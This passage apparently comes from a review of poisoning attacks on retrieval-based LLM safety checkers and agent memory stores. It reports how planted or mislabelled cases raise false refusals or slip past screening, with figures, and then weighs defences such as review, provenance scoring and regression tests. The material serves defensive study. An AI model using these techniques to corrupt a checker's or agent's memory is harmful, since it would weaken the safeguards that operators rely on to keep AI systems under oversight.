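These tests also don't represent the worst an attacker could do. With 8 or 2 bad cases in the store, random draws would return 1 or 0.25 bad cases on average, close to the figures in the table, so the planted cases were not placed where the search would return them often. Luo and colleagues call the third level a worst case, but they replaced only one of the three cases. An average over the whole benchmark could also hide serious damage to the verdicts on one kind of record.

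The published scores suggest that the forged case mainly caused false alarms. If the third-level test covered all 564 records, the judge flagged about 68 safe records, up from 54 when it worked alone, and missed about 29 unsafe ones, down from 52.

### False alarms and missed harm

Choi and colleagues used HarmBench to measure the two kinds of damage separately for Membrane. In one set of tests, the planted cells described harmless requests as harmful. Some attackers could influence only the feedback the system learns from, while others could write cells directly into the store.

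| Attacker's access | Planted cells | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.8 |
| Feedback only | 10% | 10.8 |
| Feedback only | 20% | 15.4 |
| Direct | 10% | 22.1 |
| Direct | 20% | 32.1 |

In the other set, the planted cells described harmful requests as harmless. The guard never allowed more than 2.5% of harmful requests, compared with 2.1% before the tampering. Choi and colleagues explain that the guard uses cells as context and doesn't have to follow them. The requests may also have been easier to recognise than those in the main HarmBench tests, where the guard allowed an average of 9.1%. Planted cells might do more damage on requests that the guard can't judge correctly without help.

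Class-RAG's analyser had a similar bias. When Chen and colleagues reversed the labels on its stored cases, it was far more likely to adopt a false "unsafe" label than a false "safe" one. Tampering that causes false alarms is still serious, because a checker that refuses a third of harmless requests is close to unusable and the operator may switch it off.

Membrane's relevance critic gave only partial protection, rejecting 33% to 44% of the planted cells that the search returned. This makes sense because a planted cell can be relevant and still wrong.

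Research on how tampering affects retrieval predates these systems. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, compared retrieved examples with randomly chosen ones on six text classification tasks, none of them about safety. They mostly used LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, with eight examples in the prompt. They altered either the input or the examples, then measured what share of the original accuracy the model lost.

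When Yu and colleagues altered the input, the best retrieval method lost about 5 points less than random examples. When they altered the examples, retrieval lost about 2 points more than random selection, which they attribute to the model relying too heavily on closely matching examples. That difference is small next to the total loss, since swapping the examples' labels removed about 90% of the model's accuracy with either retrieved or random examples. In a second version of the label test, retrieval did slightly better than random selection. Models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to swapped labels. Swapped labels hardly affected the general-purpose judges that Alloula and colleagues tested in 2026, so the 2024 figures are a poor guide to current checkers.

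Yu and colleagues also proposed a defence, DARD, which adds altered copies of examples to the store with their correct labels, so that an altered input can retrieve examples with similar alterations. On one task, the average loss from altered inputs fell by 11 points with two search methods and by 30 with a third. The 15 points in the paper's summary come from comparing one search method with DARD to a different one without it. DARD protects against altered inputs but doesn't check whether the stored cases are genuine. Later defences try to keep bad entries out or limit their influence.

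### Reviewing new entries

The most direct safeguard is to have a person approve every new case before the search can return it. Reviewers should first judge the input without seeing the proposed verdict and explanation, because a fluent argument for a wrong verdict could persuade them. They also need to approve changes and deletions, since removing the only case about a harm may do as much damage as adding a false one. Review takes staff time and delays urgent updates, and it is hardest for a store that collects thousands of cases automatically.

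Software can screen entries faster, but it may miss false entries that look ordinary. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested the screening in Aegis, a memory system for AI agents that his own company develops. The screening caught 83% of instructions hidden in outside material, but none of 360 ordinary sentences that stated false facts. Those sentences made up only 1.2% of the memory, yet they cut the agent's accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85% to 30%. A false statement about how many playlists a user has contains nothing suspicious, and the screening program cannot look up the real number.

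A safety case is easier to check, because a second judge can read the stored input and form its own verdict. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) uses this in a checker for agents' actions, which stores a case only if two language models agree on the verdict. The share of correct cases in the store rose from 70% to 97%, and accuracy on actions whose danger depends on intent rose from 70% to 84%. Storing one judge's verdicts unchecked had raised that accuracy by only about 2 points.

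The check also keeps some correct cases out of the store. If 70 of every 100 candidates are correct, a store that is 97% correct can contain at most 72 of them, so the check must reject at least 28. The rejected cases are probably the difficult ones, where a precedent would help most. Yang's test covers only the judges' own mistakes, and a case designed to mislead one language model could well mislead two.

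### Recording where each case came from

An operator can record who or what supplied each case, when, and who approved it. If a source turns out to be unreliable, the operator can then find and remove everything it supplied. Copies and summaries should keep the record of where their material came from, or outside content will look like the operator's own.

The search can also take into account where an entry came from. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives each entry a trust score when it arrives and checks the score again at retrieval. That score depends partly on the entry's content, which an attacker controls. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that a confident-sounding false entry can get a high score. Its remedy is to use the lower of a content score and an origin score, so that good writing can't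 make up for a doubtful source.

Choosing how much weight to give origin is difficult. In simplified form, Aegis ranks entries by

score = w × similarity + v × trust

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside material. An outside entry therefore ranks higher only if its similarity is greater by more than 0.7 × v / w. With the product's standard weights, w = 0.60 and v = 0.15, that margin is 0.175. Karunanidhi's false entries had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. With w = 0.45 and v = 0.35, the margin is 0.544, and accuracy under attack recovered from 30% to 47.5%.

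Under the stronger setting, accuracy fell from 86% to 4% when the true answers came from outside sources and nobody was attacking, because the search no longer returned any of the entries that held the answers. Yet false entries still made up 8.8% of the retrieved material in the main attack test. The penalty can evidently suppress true outside entries more than false ones, because the false ones matched the questions so closely.

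Choi and colleagues had more success with a simpler rule, which multiplies the similarity of every unvetted cell by 0.1. The search then returned none of the planted cells, and refusals of harmless requests went back to between 10.0% and 10.8%. Since similarity in Membrane runs from 0 to 1, an unvetted cell can score at most 0.1, and almost any vetted cell will rank above it. In practice, the rule quarantines new cells, including useful ones, until someone reviews them, so it works well if review is quick. Choi and colleagues didn't test an attacker who also knows the guard's prompt and designs cells to exploit it.

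Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved entries can come from untrusted sources, though he hasn't built or tested this. Even a limit of one may be too high for a checker that retrieves only three cases, given what one forged case did to AgentAuditor.

Checks at retrieval also have drawbacks when nobody is attacking. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defences on an agent's memory of ordinary conversations. In one, a language model checked each retrieved memory and dropped any it classed as untrustworthy. It dropped 2.2% of them, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory, and a blind audit of 50 dropped memories found good reason for removing only 2. None of the defences measurably lowered accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. Using all four together added 4.5% to the text processed. The agent retrieved 10 memories for each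 question, so losing one was often harmless, but a checker that retrieved three cases would lose a third of its evidence if one were dropped.

### Clustering and agreement between cases

Luo and colleagues credit AgentAuditor's clustering with filtering out all 6 mislabelled records when 1.1% of the records were mislabelled. But picking 24 of the 564 records at random would also have missed all 6 about 77% of the time. When 9.9% were mislabelled, prompts contained an average of 0.19 bad cases, compared with the 0.30 expected by chance. That average would be consistent with one or two bad cases among the selected records, and random selection would produce two or fewer more than half the time.

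Clustering may do little against tampering. FINCH doesn't use the verdicts, so it can't detect an ordinary record with the wrong label, and the unusual records it leaves out may be genuine examples of rare harms. Clustering helps keep a store small enough to review, but it shouldn't replace the review.

Another safeguard is to act on a precedent only when several retrieved cases support it. This limits the effect of a single bad case, but a new or rare harm may have only one genuine case in the store, and the checker would then ignore that case. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) also warns that an attacker can plant several entries to create a false consensus. An operator should count how many independent sources support a verdict, which again depends on reliable records of origin.

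### Testing after every update

An operator can also keep a fixed set of labelled inputs outside the store and run the checker on them after each update. The set should cover every important kind of harm, along with harmless inputs that resemble each one. The operator should track which verdicts changed as well as overall accuracy, because a planted case may affect very few inputs. If it changes 5 of 500 verdicts, accuracy moves by at most one percentage point, but a list of those 5 would show a reviewer where to look.

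Running the full test every time can take a lot of compute and cancel much of the speed of updating a store. It takes less compute to repeat the search for every test input and then judge again only the inputs whose retrieved cases have changed, since the analyser would get exactly the same prompt as before for the rest. The operator can do the same with a sample of recent traffic, which may include inputs near the new case that the fixed test set lacks.

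A changed verdict doesn't prove tampering, since legitimate updates can also change verdicts unintentionally. As Membrane learned from new attacks, it refused harmless requests more often in 11 of 12 tests, without any tampering. The operator therefore needs to keep earlier versions of the store to be able to reverse a bad update while someone works out its cause.
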